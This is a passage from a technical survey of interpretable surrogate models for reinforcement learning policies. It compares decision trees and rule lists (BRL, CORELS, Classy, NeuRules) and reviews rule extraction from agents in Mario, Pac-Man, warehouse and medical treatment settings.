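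These figures also depend on which states the teacher visits. The staircase with 25 steps is wrong only in a strip along the diagonal where gap and speed differ by less than 0.02, so it makes no errors if the teacher never visits that strip. If the teacher's states all lie in the strip and are spread evenly within it, the staircase is wrong in about 25% of them. A policy that brakes on one side of a line and coasts on the other may well keep the car close to that line, in which case an estimate based on states spread evenly over the whole state space underestimates the error.

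On a wet road the boundary becomes gap = 2 × speed, because speed and wetness interact. This interaction adds very little to the size of a tree with oblique splits, since the exact tree given earlier has only four leaves.

A tree with single-feature tests needs a separate staircase for the wet side, with 13 steps at speeds up to 0.5 and one more leaf for higher speeds, where the car always brakes. This adds 27 leaves to the 50 for the dry side. The list needs 14 extra rules. It saves a little because the car brakes on a wet road in every state where it would brake on a dry one, so the first 25 rules don't need a condition on the road.

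The diagonals therefore account for most of the tree's size, and the interaction for much less. The dry-road score is additive, yet it takes 50 leaves. Friedman and Popescu's interaction statistic H² can even be high when the tree is small. To swing a car's nose to the right, a driver turns the wheel right when moving forwards and left when reversing. To swing it left, the driver does the opposite. If all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone has any average effect on the choice and H² takes its highest value, 1, but a tree for this policy needs only four leaves. The strength of an interaction is therefore a poor guide to how large a surrogate has to be.

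The steering example is the smallest case of *parity*, in which the outcome depends on whether the number of features that are on is odd or even. Changing any one feature flips the outcome, so a leaf reached without testing every feature would contain both odd and even states. Each path therefore has to test all k features, and the tree has 2^k leaves, or 1,024 for ten features.

Rivest gives the corresponding list, with one rule for each odd state and a default for the even ones. It has 2^(k−1) rules with k conditions each, or 512 rules for ten features. He doesn't prove that no shorter list exists, but the first rule of any exact list must mention all k features, for the same reason that a leaf must. The list is again smaller only when measured in rules, since it contains 5,120 conditions and the tree contains 1,023 tests.

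Parity is much easier to express with oblique splits. The outcome depends only on the sum of the features, so ten thresholds on that sum divide the states into eleven groups, one for each possible count. A person would probably also describe the policy by counting. The tree and list are enormous because of the tests they use, so their size doesn't show that the policy is complicated.

### Why greedy splitting fails on parity

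Even when a small exact tree exists, an algorithm has to find it. CART and most other tree algorithms are *greedy*, meaning they choose the test that best separates the outcomes at the current node without looking ahead. Pagallo's standard algorithm chooses the feature with the highest mutual information, which is the one that most reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and stops when no feature reduces it.

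If all combinations of features are equally common, this procedure fails on parity at the first step. Exactly half of the states where x1 is on are odd, and the same is true where x1 is off. Every other feature is just as uninformative. A test improves accuracy only once the tree has tested all the other features, so the algorithm stops with a single leaf that is right half the time. For two features, a tree with four leaves would be perfect.

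In a finite sample, chance will make some feature look slightly useful, and that feature may be irrelevant. Pagallo tested parity of four and of five features, with irrelevant features added. FRINGE found an exact representation for four, but for five it couldn't improve much on the standard algorithm's poor result. FRINGE builds its new features from the bottom of the first tree, so they are of little use if that tree is mostly noise.

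A reinforcement learning agent rarely visits all combinations of features equally often, which helps a greedy algorithm somewhat. Suppose each feature is independently on in 70% of states. With two features, testing the first one separates the outcomes 70 to 30. With five, the split is only about 51.3 to 48.7, which is too close to even to tell from chance in a small sample. A greedily fitted surrogate is therefore likely to miss high-order interactions even if it has enough leaves to represent them.

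### A theory of interpretable approximations

The calculations so far concern single policies and mostly a single distribution of states. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask what holds for any yes/no decision and any distribution. Let c be the set of states in which the teacher brakes, and let H be the collection of simple tests that a tree may use, such as all single-feature thresholds or all oblique splits. Their measure of size is depth, and they define three properties:

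- c is *approximable* by H if, for every distribution of states and every error ε above 0, some finite tree with tests from H has an error of at most ε.
- c is *interpretable* by H if there is also a function f such that, for every distribution, trees of depth f(ε) are enough once ε is small enough. How small may depend on the distribution.
- c is *uniformly interpretable* by H if one such function works for all distributions and all values of ε.

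Bressan and colleagues prove that there are only three cases if H has a finite VC dimension, as both thresholds and oblique splits on a fixed number of features do. Either c is not approximable, or it is approximable but not interpretable, or a constant depth is enough for every distribution and every error, however small. There are no grades between these in which the depth grows slowly for some policies and quickly for others.

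The route to constant depth starts from a very weak guarantee. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth d has an error of at most ½ − γ, which is only slightly better than guessing. The proof then has four steps:

1. Take any finite set of states. Some tree of depth d beats guessing for every way of weighting those states, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem there is a random mixture of such trees that is right with a probability of at least ½ + γ in each state separately.
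2. Draw r trees from the mixture and let them vote. If r is large enough, the majority is right in every state of the set. Because the VC dimension is finite, the r needed does not depend on how many states there are.
3. Combine the trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to each new leaf, and so on. The final leaves record the majority vote, and the depth is at most r × d.
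4. For any distribution, choose a large enough set of states to represent it. A tree of this depth that is perfect on the set then has an error of at most ε on the distribution. A smaller ε requires a larger set but not a deeper tree.

"Constant" does not mean small. For a general H, Bressan and colleagues also prove an explicit bound on the depth,

depth ≤ d/(2γ²) × ln(1/(2ε)).

If trees of depth 3 are always at least 60% accurate, then γ is 0.1, and reaching an error of 1% takes a depth of at most about 587. The required depth may be much lower, but nobody could read a tree 587 levels deep.

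A disk illustrates all three cases. If the tests are thresholds on only one coordinate, a tree can't approximate the disk because it can't separate points that differ only in the other coordinate. With arbitrary oblique splits, the disk is approximable but not interpretable, because a distribution can concentrate ever more closely around the edge, where a polygon with few sides makes mistakes. If no states lie in a thin ring just outside the edge, the boundary of a fixed polygon fits inside that ring and the disk becomes uniformly interpretable. For a ring whose width is 5% of the disk's radius, a polygon with 11 sides is enough.

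The dry-road diagonal belongs in the middle case if the tree can only use single-feature thresholds. Suppose 10,000 pairs of states lie along the diagonal, with one state of each pair just above it and the other just below, close enough together that one threshold can separate at most one pair. A tree of depth 6 has at most 63 thresholds, so it leaves at least 9,937 pairs unseparated and gets one state wrong in each, for a minimum error of about 49.7%. With more pairs, the same happens at any fixed depth, so even the weak guarantee fails. A tree that can use oblique splits represents the diagonal exactly at depth 1.

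The theory's implications for a neural policy also depend on which tests the tree can use. Many networks consist of units that output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. If such a network chooses between two actions, a tree of oblique splits can copy it exactly by testing whether each unit's sum is positive, one unit at a time, and then testing which action has the higher value. Oblique splits are enough because, once the earlier answers are known, each unit's sum and the final difference between the action values are linear in the original features. A network with 128 such units therefore has an exact tree of depth at most 129. It belongs to the uniformly interpretable case, but its tree could have up to 2^129 leaves.

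So membership in that case is not evidence that a readable surrogate exists. A measured fidelity also doesn't show which case a policy belongs to, because it concerns one distribution and the theorem covers all of them. A policy in the middle case may still have a good small tree on the states its agent visits, as the diagonal does when those states are not close to it. The theorem is also only about whether trees exist. Bressan and colleagues leave open how to find them and how many examples that would take. Their error measure counts wrong yes/no decisions, so it doesn't cover lost return or the accuracy of the probabilities in a rule list.

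## How a probabilistic rule list is learned

A small list that matches the teacher well may exist but be hard to find. With 2,000 candidate antecedents (the "if" parts of rules), there are about 3 × 10¹⁶ ordered lists of five rules. A learning method has to choose the antecedents, order them and estimate each rule's probabilities, which it can only do by ruling out most lists in advance. The lists it rules out largely determine which joint effects of features the learned list can contain.

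The main methods come from tabular classification, where each row describes a case, such as a patient, and the label is an outcome, such as a stroke. The same algorithms can fit a surrogate unchanged, with states as the rows and the teacher's actions as the labels. But their published scores measure accuracy on cases such as patients and loan applicants, not fidelity to a policy.

### Bayesian Rule Lists

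Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, introduced Bayesian Rule Lists (BRL), a method that calculates how probable each list is, given the data:

p(list | data) ∝ p(data | list) × p(list)

The first factor on the right is higher for lists that fit the data well. The second is the *prior*, which is higher for short lists with short rules.

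BRL first mines candidate antecedents. A standard algorithm finds every combination of yes/no features that has at most C conditions and applies to at least a minimum share of the data, called the *minimum support*. Numerical features must be binned beforehand, such as into ages 40–49 and 50–59. After mining, BRL can't move a threshold or add a condition to an antecedent. If no candidate describes a joint effect, the list can only express it through the order of several rules.

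**The prior.** The number of rules m and the number of conditions c in each rule follow Poisson distributions, cut off at the available values:

p(m) ∝ λᵐ/m!  and  p(c) ∝ ηᶜ/c!

Here m is at most the number of candidates, and c runs from 1 to C, skipping any length with no candidates left. All unused candidates of the chosen length are equally likely. The user sets λ to roughly the expected number of rules and η to roughly the expected number of conditions per rule.

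**The probabilities.** A rule *captures* a state if it is the first rule in the list that applies there. BRL gives each rule's probabilities a *Dirichlet* prior, which works like adding a few imaginary observations, or pseudocounts, to the real ones. Suppose a rule captures 100 states, in which the teacher brakes 90 times, coasts 8 times and accelerates twice. With one pseudocount per action, the probabilities are

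- brake: (90 + 1)/103 = 0.88
- coast: (8 + 1)/103 = 0.09
- accelerate: (2 + 1)/103 = 0.03

If the rule captured only ten states, nine with braking and one with coasting, the probabilities would be 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. BRL can also attach a 95% credible interval to each probability. For braking, the interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.94 with 100 states and from about 0.52 to 0.95 with ten. The interval reflects the limited amount of data, not whether the agent itself chooses at random.

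**The marginal likelihood.** To compare lists, BRL needs p(data | list), averaged over all the probabilities each rule might have. For each rule, this average equals the result of a simple procedure. Go through the captured states one at a time, calculate the probability that the pseudocount formula gives to each action just before counting it, and multiply these probabilities together. With three possible actions, the sequence brake, brake, coast gives 1/3 × 2/4 × 1/5 = 1/30, and any other order gives the same result. Over the whole list, including the default,

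p(data | list) ∝ ∏ⱼ [ ∏ₗ Γ(Nⱼₗ + αₗ) / Γ(∑ₗ (Nⱼₗ + αₗ)) ],

where Nⱼₗ is the number of states with action l that rule j captures, αₗ is the pseudocount, and Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers. The value is highest when each rule captures states that mostly share one action.

BRL searches the possible lists with the *Metropolis-Hastings* algorithm. It starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes one of three changes, each equally often: add a candidate, remove a rule, or move a rule to another position. A change near the top alters what every later rule captures, so BRL has to update the counts for those rules too. The algorithm always accepts a more probable list and sometimes accepts a less probable one, with a correction for how often each kind of proposal comes up. It can therefore undo a poor first rule, which a greedy tree algorithm can't. In the long run, it visits each list in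 proportion to its probability.

**Choosing one list.** The most probable list is often too short, because there are so many long lists that each gets only a tiny share of the prior. Letham and colleagues instead take the most probable list among those whose length and average number of conditions per rule are close to the averages for the sampled lists. They can also average the predictions of all the sampled lists, but the result is no longer a single list that people can read.

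### How much evidence a joint rule needs

BRL's prior favors a rule with one condition over a rule with two that fits equally well. Suppose there are 50 yes/no features, at most two conditions per rule, λ = 3 and η = 1. The teacher brakes in half of the recorded states. A candidate rule captures half of the states, and the teacher brakes in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest. The table shows how many times more probable a list with this one rule is than a list with only a default.

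| | 20 states | 40 states |
|---|---|---|
| The rule has one condition | 13 | 14,200 |
| The rule has two conditions | 0.26 | 290 |

With 20 states, the rule improves the marginal likelihood by a factor of 321. If the rule has a single condition, the prior multiplies this by 3 × 2/3 × 1/50, or 0.04. If it has a pair of conditions, the prior multiplies the 321 by 3 × 1/3 × 1/1,225, or about 0.0008, mainly because there are 1,225 pairs to choose from. With a pair, BRL would therefore give a higher posterior probability to having no rule. With 40 states in the same proportions, the factor from the data rises to about 355,000, while the prior stays the same.

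The prior therefore makes it hard to learn joint effects that appear in only a few states. But it does little to limit the size of a surrogate, because a researcher can have the teacher label as many states as they like. If the boundary is diagonal, each extra step of the staircase that approximates it improves the fit slightly, and with enough data even a slight improvement outweighs the prior.

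### Tic-tac-toe and stroke risk

Letham and colleagues tested BRL on all the final positions of tic-tac-toe, where the task is to decide whether X has won. X wins by filling all three squares in any of eight lines. BRL found all eight lines and classified every test position correctly. CART, the greedy tree algorithm, reached 90% accuracy and a similar algorithm, C5.0, reached 94%, although trees can represent the answer exactly. The test somewhat favoured BRL, because the researchers had set λ to 8 and η to 3, the actual number of rules and of conditions per rule. A cap of two conditions per rule would have excluded all eight rules.

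They did use that cap in their main application, which was to predict strokes in 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The features were age, gender and 4,146 drugs and medical conditions. Each antecedent also had to apply to at least 10% of patients, or about 1,000 people in each training set, so no rule could describe a rarer combination. Around 2,200 candidates remained. One of the resulting lists was:

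1. If hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and age over 60, the stroke risk is 58.9%.
2. Else if cerebrovascular disorder, 47.8%.
3. Else if transient ischaemic attack, 23.8%.
4. Else if a narrowed or blocked carotid artery without infarction, 15.8%.
5. Else if altered state of consciousness and age over 60, 16.0%.
6. Else if age 70 or under, 4.6%.
7. Else 8.7%.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had a stroke above a random patient who didn't. Single BRL lists scored 0.756 on average, clearly better than CART, which grows trees greedily and scored 0.704, but slightly worse than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features without interactions and scored 0.767. A random forest scored 0.774, and averaging over the sampled lists raised BRL's score to 0.775.

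### Faster search and ordered probabilities

Yang, Rudin and Seltzer (2017), in *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists*, kept the pre-mined antecedents and the probabilistic rules but made the algorithm about 100 times faster, partly by deriving bounds that screen out unpromising lists. The candidate antecedents still limit which joint effects of features a list can represent. Proença and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, describe the method as limited to two outcomes and unable to handle many more than 1,000 candidates. Fifty yes/no features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so a low cap on the number of conditions per antecedent may be necessary in practice.

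The stroke list is slightly awkward to use because its risks don't fall steadily. Rule 6 gives a risk of 4.6%, but the default gives 8.7%. Wang and Rudin (2015), in *Falling Rule Lists*, proposed lists in which the probability of the outcome must decrease from each rule to the next, so that the people most at risk come first. They learned these lists with a Bayesian method. Chen and Rudin (2018), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, instead minimise a weighted error rate plus a fixed penalty per rule. In their bank marketing example, the probability that a client subscribes falls from 0.65 in the first rule to 0.07 in the default.

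The falling order makes the list somewhat less expressive. If the list is used to choose between braking and coasting, all the rules above a certain point predict braking and everything below it predicts coasting. The car therefore brakes exactly when at least one of the upper antecedents holds, which makes the list a k-DNF formula. Rivest found that ordinary lists are more expressive than this because they can put an exception first, whereas a falling list for braking can't start with a rule that makes braking unlikely. With three or more actions, it would also be unclear which action's probability should fall.

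The requirement can exclude useful lists for trivial reasons. Chen and Rudin describe a dataset with 14 positive and 5 negative cases, and an antecedent that captures 8 positive and 3 negative ones. The rule's probability would be 8/11, or 0.73, and the probability for the remaining cases would be 6/8, or 0.75. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it rules the list out. They therefore also developed "softly falling" lists, which relax the requirement.

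### CORELS and the certified optimum

The Bayesian search gives no proof that a better list doesn't exist. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, which does provide one. It minimises

R = share of cases misclassified + λK,

where K is the number of rules and λ is now the cost of each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

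CORELS builds lists from the top and discards any beginning that can't lead to an optimal list. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and a 10% error, so R = 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. A different two-rule beginning already misclassifies 12% of all cases. Adding more rules can't correct those mistakes, because the first matching rule always decides. Every list that starts this way therefore has an R of at least 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14, and CORELS can skip them all. It also compares beginnings that contain the same antecedents in different orders and keeps only the best order. When no beginnings are left, the best list found is optimal.

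On datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidates, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. HybridCORELS later adapted this search to models in which a list handles some cases and an opaque model handles the rest.

The certificate covers only lists made from the chosen candidates, which depend on the bins. Angelino and colleagues point out that every model must make mistakes when cases have identical features but different labels. Binning produces many such cases. Suppose gap and speed are each cut into six equal bins. The dry-road diagonal then passes through six of the 36 squares and divides each in half. Any list built from these bins misclassifies half of each of those six squares, so its error is at least 1/12, or 8.3%, however many rules it has. A six-step staircase with freely chosen thresholds has half that error.

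Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in a list that minimizes this objective captures at least a share λ of the data. With λ = 0.01, an optimal surrogate can't contain a rule for a dangerous combination of features that occurs in 0.5% of states. Resampling the states by importance, as VIPER does, could raise the combination's share above λ. Unlike BRL's prior, the penalty per rule in CORELS doesn't lose influence as the dataset grows, so its lists stay short however many states the teacher labels.

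The loss of probabilities is harder to repair. Each rule in CORELS predicts the majority label of the cases it captures. A researcher could calculate the label frequencies afterwards, but the algorithm would already have chosen the rules without regard to them. Suppose the teacher brakes in 99% of one group of states and in 60% of another. A rule that separates the two groups doesn't change the number of mistakes, because the prediction is "brake" for both. CORELS penalizes each added rule, so it would leave this one out, whereas BRL would add it, given enough data.

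CORELS becomes slow on large datasets, which is a drawback when the teacher can supply millions of labelled states. Pellegrina and Vandin run an exact solver such as CORELS on a random sample and guarantee that the result is nearly optimal for the full dataset. By their formula, if the optimal value of R is at most 0.1, a sample of about 12,200 states is enough to get within 0.05 of it with 95% confidence. This figure is for lists of up to five rules with two conditions each, drawn from 50 features. Allowing three conditions per rule raises it to about 15,500. The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the full dataset. The solver's other limits still apply, including yes/no features and hard labels.

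### Classy

An agent often has more than two actions, and few of these methods were built for that. Proença and van Leeuwen designed their algorithm, Classy, for any number of classes. It follows the *minimum description length* principle, which selects the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data:

total length = bits to describe the list + bits to describe the labels, given the list

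A longer list takes more bits to write down but can reduce the number needed to encode the labels. Classy encodes the labels one at a time, using the smoothed frequencies of the earlier labels. With equal pseudocounts, the length of this label code is the negative logarithm of BRL's marginal likelihood. Classy replaces BRL's prior with the description of the list, so the user chooses only the set of candidates, not λ or η.

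On a dataset of 101 animals in seven classes, Classy produced four rules and a default, with a test accuracy of 87%. Its first rule gives animals without a backbone a 0.55 probability of being invertebrates and a 0.45 probability of being bugs, which the dataset treats as a separate class. A rule for a driving agent could similarly divide probability between braking and coasting.

Classy's search is greedy. It repeatedly adds the candidate that shortens the total description most, and it doesn't revise earlier choices. It handles joint effects better than greedy splitting in a tree because each candidate is a complete combination of conditions. In the steering example, the turn depends jointly on the direction of travel and the desired swing of the nose, so CART has no useful first split. Classy can add "moving forwards and nose to the right" in one step if the miner has found it. Classy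 is still limited by its candidates and bins, and an early rule can capture cases that later rules would have handled better.

### NeuRules: learning thresholds, rules and order together

All of these methods fix the thresholds and candidates before the search begins. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) introduced NeuRules, which learns the thresholds, the conditions and the order at the same time. It uses gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent changes each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work on a strict rule list, because a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on the error. NeuRules therefore starts with a soft version of the list and gradually hardens it.

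**Soft thresholds.** Each condition requires a feature x to lie between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. Instead of being true or false, it has the value

π = 1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t)),

where t is a *temperature* that falls from 0.2 to 0.05 during training. For the condition "speed above 0.5", a speed of 0.55 gives a value of 0.56 at the start and 0.73 at the end. Each rule has its own bounds, so two rules can use different thresholds for the same feature.

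**The relaxed conjunction.** A rule starts with a condition on every feature, and each condition has a weight w. The degree to which the whole rule applies is

h = ∑w / ∑ [w × (1 + s)/(π + s)], with s = ε/∑w,

where ε is a small constant, such as 0.001. If s were 0, this would be a weighted harmonic mean, which is 0 whenever any condition with a positive weight fails. It would also stay at 0 after any small change to the weights, so training couldn't discover that the failing condition was unnecessary. With two conditions of weight 1, of which one holds and one fails, the slack s makes h about 0.001 instead. That is enough for the gradient to work. When training pushes a rule to apply in some state, it lowers the weights of the conditions that fail there, and conditions with a weight of 0 drop out of the rule.

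**Learned priorities.** Each rule also has a priority p, and the rule with the highest value of h × p determines the prediction. During training, this choice is also soft, so all rules contribute, and those with higher values contribute more. In a run on heart disease data, the leading rule had about 75% of the total influence at the start and 99% at the end.

After training, NeuRules converts its rules into an ordinary rule list by fixing the thresholds, keeping only the conditions with positive weights, and sorting the rules by priority. Each rule's probabilities come from scores learned while the rules still overlapped, so they may not match the label frequencies among the examples that the rule captures in the final list. Recomputing the probabilities from label counts in the training data would fix this.

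NeuRules doesn't limit the number of conditions or set a strict minimum support. It adds a small penalty for rules that decide less than 20% of the cases, but with ten rules, a rule that decides none adds only 0.0016 to the training loss. The user has to choose the number of rules in advance.

### NeuRules compared with older learners

Xu and colleagues compared nine learners on 22 two-class datasets, allowing ten rules. For the older search-based methods, they cut numerical features at five points. The table shows the settings for four of the learners and the lengths of the rules they produced.

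| Learner | Cap on conditions | Minimum support | Median conditions per rule | Mean conditions per rule | Datasets without a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists | 3 | 5% | 2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| CORELS | 5 | 1% | 2 | 1.8 | 7 |
| Classy | 5 | not stated | 3 | 2.9 | 0 |
| NeuRules | none | soft penalty | 4 | 7.9 | 0 |

A missing result means the learner ran for more than 24 hours. Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists exceeded this limit only on the four datasets with the most features (86 to 286). The likely cause is the number of candidates, since 286 yes/no features can form about 3.9 million triples.

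The researchers scored the lists by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. NeuRules had the highest average, 0.79, and was best or tied for best on nine of the 22 datasets. It fell furthest behind on data about Covid patients in intensive care, where it scored 0.57 and both Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists and RIPPER, a greedy rule learner from 1995, scored 0.64. On the Titanic data it scored 0.75, below a simple greedy list's 0.78.

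NeuRules had its clearest win on the Ring dataset, by 0.92 to 0.83. All 20 features in Ring are numerical, and Xu and colleagues take the result as evidence that learned thresholds help. But Magic, Phoneme and Diabetes also have only numerical features, and on each of them a method that used pre-binned features scored slightly higher. When the researchers gave NeuRules itself pre-binned features, its average score fell. The size of the drop is uncertain, because for one kind of binning they report 0.03 in the text and 0.14 in the detailed results.

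Some of the older methods' low scores probably reflect faulty runs. On the Phishing dataset, where 56% of the cases belong to the larger class, a simple greedy list reached 89% accuracy. Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists reached 56%, the same as always guessing the larger class, and CORELS reached 44%, the same as always guessing the smaller one. CORELS should never do worse on its training data than guessing the larger class, because it can always choose a list with only a default rule. On the 18 datasets that Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists finished, its average score was 0.73 and NeuRules' was 0.78, and about half of that gap comes from Phishing alone. NeuRules won on eight of the 18, lost on six and tied on four.

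Six more datasets had three to nine classes, which is closer to the case of an agent with several actions. NeuRules matched or beat both Classy and RL-Net on five of them. RL-Net is an earlier neural learner that can't change the order of its rules.

The lengths of the rules are as informative about joint effects as the scores are. CORELS was allowed five conditions per rule but used fewer than two on average, so something other than the cap evidently kept its rules short. NeuRules combined more features, but its rules have a mean of 7.9 conditions and a median of 4, so a minority of them are very long. A very long rule may record a joint effect that the other methods miss, but few readers could say what the effect is. Each condition is also still a limit on a single feature. On the dry-road diagonal, ten rules with freely chosen thresholds can reduce the error to 2.5% at best, using an even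 staircase, while the minimum for six equal bins is 8.3%. Neither list contains the comparison between gap and speed.

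## Rule lists extracted from reinforcement learning policies

Learning rules from a policy differs from learning them from a table of patients. In many states several actions are equally good, so the teacher's choice among them is arbitrary, and a few critical states can determine the outcome of a whole episode. The rules that researchers have extracted from actual agents mostly give a single action, without probabilities.

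### Labels that allow several actions

Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, adapted CN2, a rule learner from 1989. CN2 builds an ordered list one rule at a time. It searches for a good rule, adds it to the list, sets aside the cases it covers and continues with the rest. Each candidate rule gets the score

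share of cases covered × (accuracy on those cases − share of all cases with the rule's action).

A rule therefore scores well if it covers many cases and its action is much more common among them than overall.

Ordinary CN2 needs exactly one label per state. If the teacher gives "up" and "right" nearly equal probabilities, the label is a matter of chance and the learner fits noise. Coppens and colleagues instead label each state with the set of actions that are at least 90% as probable as the most likely one. If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, the set contains the first two actions. A rule counts as correct if its action is in the set.

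They illustrated this with a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent walks to the top right corner and is penalised for entering mud near the centre. Set-valued CN2 needed two rules, one to go right until the last column and one to go up from there. Ordinary CN2, given one randomly chosen optimal action per cell, divided the grid into several sectors. The random labels explain the difference. On a grid without mud, moving right is optimal in all 380 cells outside the last column, but only about 52.5% of those cells would be labelled "right", so the simple rule would look barely better than guessing.

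The two rules lead the agent straight through the mud. Coppens and colleagues correct such errors with a refinement phase:

1. Run the teacher for an episode.
2. At each step, note which rule applies and which action it gives.
3. If the teacher takes a different action, add the state and the teacher's action to that rule's own training set.
4. Balance each training set with states that the rule got right.
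5. Restart CN2 from each rule, so that it can add conditions and split the rule into more specific ones.

In the grid, this turned two rules into seven and restored optimal behaviour. One of the new rules moves the agent up only in columns 8 and 9 of row 10, a condition on both coordinates. Readers can still see which general rule each new rule refines.

### The Mario rules

The main test used a level of the Mario AI benchmark, a version of Super Mario Bros. for research. The teacher received 2,400 yes/no inputs describing a 10-by-10 grid of squares around Mario and chose among six actions. Coppens and colleagues recorded 50 episodes and mined rules from the upper right quarter of the grid. They allowed five conditions per rule and required each rule to cover at least 20 states.

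The resulting list has nine rules and a default, with 16 conditions in total. Three rules move Mario right, for example when there is a red coin directly in front of him and a brick in another specific square. The other six rules and the default make him jump. The ninth rule is redundant because the default gives the same action.

Mario jumps too often to finish the level when he follows this list of ten rules. After refinement, the rules earned returns similar to the teacher's over 50 episodes. One refined rule, derived from the fourth rule in the original list, has seven conditions and moves Mario right instead of making him jump. Coppens and colleagues don't report how many rules the refined list contains, so it may be much longer than the readable ten-rule list.

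Coppens and colleagues describe the refinement as driven by performance, but its steps count every disagreement equally, regardless of how much it affects performance. They also collect disagreements only in states that the teacher visits, whereas DAgger and VIPER also use states that the surrogate visits. The label sets depend on how the teacher was trained. Coppens and colleagues chose a training algorithm that gives similar probabilities to actions of similar quality, which other algorithms may not do. The final list omits the alternative actions that allowed it to be short, so a reader who sees "go right" can't tell that going up would have been just as good.

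### Rules that test a policy

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, extract rules that cover only some states and use them to look for weaknesses in a policy. They run the greedy learner RIPPER twice for each action. One run finds positive rules for states where the agent takes the action, and the other finds negative rules for states where it gives the action the lowest value. They keep only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply at least 1% of the time.

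A researcher then supplies a symmetry of the environment. In the maze game Pac-Man, for example, the rule "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" should also hold for the other three directions. The agent plays again with the generalised rules overriding its own choices. If its return rises significantly, the policy had failed to learn the symmetry.

Tappler and colleagues tested this in six Pac-Man levels and five driving environments. On average, between 5% and 16% of the generalised rule sets revealed a weakness. Randomly generated rules of similar length revealed weaknesses more often in three of the driving environments, reaching 24% in one, so an override can raise the return without reflecting any symmetry. Combining the useful rule sets raised the average return in one highway task from 48 to 194, while doubling the training time raised it only to 74. At an intersection,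 the return rose only from 11.5 to 12.7.

The extracted rules also show a joint dependence that is a fault. In one Pac-Man level, the agent had learned not to go north when there was a wall and no food in that direction. For another direction, it had learned a narrower rule with six conditions, and enforcing the simpler rule in all directions improved play. A surrogate that replaced the six conditions with the simpler rule would describe a better policy than the agent's and hide this fault from anyone inspecting the agent.

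### Rules about objects and relations

Rules on single named features are awkward when a state contains several similar objects. *Inductive logic programming* learns rules with variables, which can refer to "some vehicle" instead of vehicle 7. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to several agents, including one that drives through an intersection with up to 15 vehicles. A single rule could be that the car slows down if some vehicle is both crossing and close. Without variables, this would take a separate rule for each vehicle, because both conditions have to hold for the same one.

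People have to define relations such as "crossing" and "close" beforehand. In an earlier study, *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (2022), McCarthy, Nair and colleagues also had to design suitable features by hand before they obtained simple, general rules summarising a deep Q-learning agent in a gridworld with lava.

Veronese and colleagues use a program that looks for the shortest set of rules fitting the recorded choices. In a warehouse task, where two robots fetch shelves marked for delivery, it produced ten rules for one robot. One rule moves the robot forward if it is carrying nothing and a marked shelf is at most one cell north. Another turns it left if it is carrying nothing, one marked shelf is at most two cells south and another is at most three cells north. Both rules apply when the robot is carrying nothing and there are marked shelves one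 cell north and two cells south. The rules have no order, so they don't determine which action the robot takes.

The researchers measure agreement by the *activation rate*, the share of the agent's choices that the rules permit. In the warehouse, it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30%, which leaves more than two thirds of the choices unexplained. Even this rate may overstate agreement, because the measure does not penalize rules for permitting other actions too, so a rule set that permitted every action in every state would score 100%.

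The rate rose most for loading a shelf and hardly changed for movements. Veronese and colleagues point out that a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns, but no other action can replace loading. Their training examples also mark every action except the recorded one as wrong, even when another is equally good. Label sets like those of Coppens and colleagues could reduce this problem.

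### Treatment lists without a teacher

Medical statisticians learn decision lists that serve directly as treatment policies. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, choose the list with the best estimated outcome for patients rather than imitating an existing policy. Their data record each patient's features, treatment and outcome. To estimate the average outcome if everyone followed a given list, they combine a model of the outcomes with a model of how patients came to receive their treatments. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either model is correct.

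The algorithm adds one rule at a time, each using at most two features, and stops when another rule brings no significant gain. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues compared it with linear regression, fitted separately for each treatment. The table shows average outcomes with ten patient features (higher is better).

| What determines the best treatment | Decision list | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
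| Two thresholds joined by "and" | 2.78 | 2.53 |
| A sum of two features | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| A weighted sum of four features | 2.89 | 3.37 |
| A comparison that includes a product of two features | 3.98 | 3.46 |

The list does better when there is an interaction than when the best treatment depends on a sum. In both simulations with sums, giving everyone the same treatment, whichever of the two is better on average, yields an average outcome of 2.0. The best possible averages, calculated from the simulations' formulas, are 2.80 with two features and 3.37 with four, so the list achieves about 88% of the possible gain with two features but only 65% with four. Single-feature thresholds have the same difficulty with the braking diagonal, though there it is measured in disagreements instead of outcomes.

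On data from 1,164 breast cancer patients, the list used only age and the level of a hormone receptor. Estimated three-year disease-free survival was 65% under the list and 66% under a regression formula with five features.

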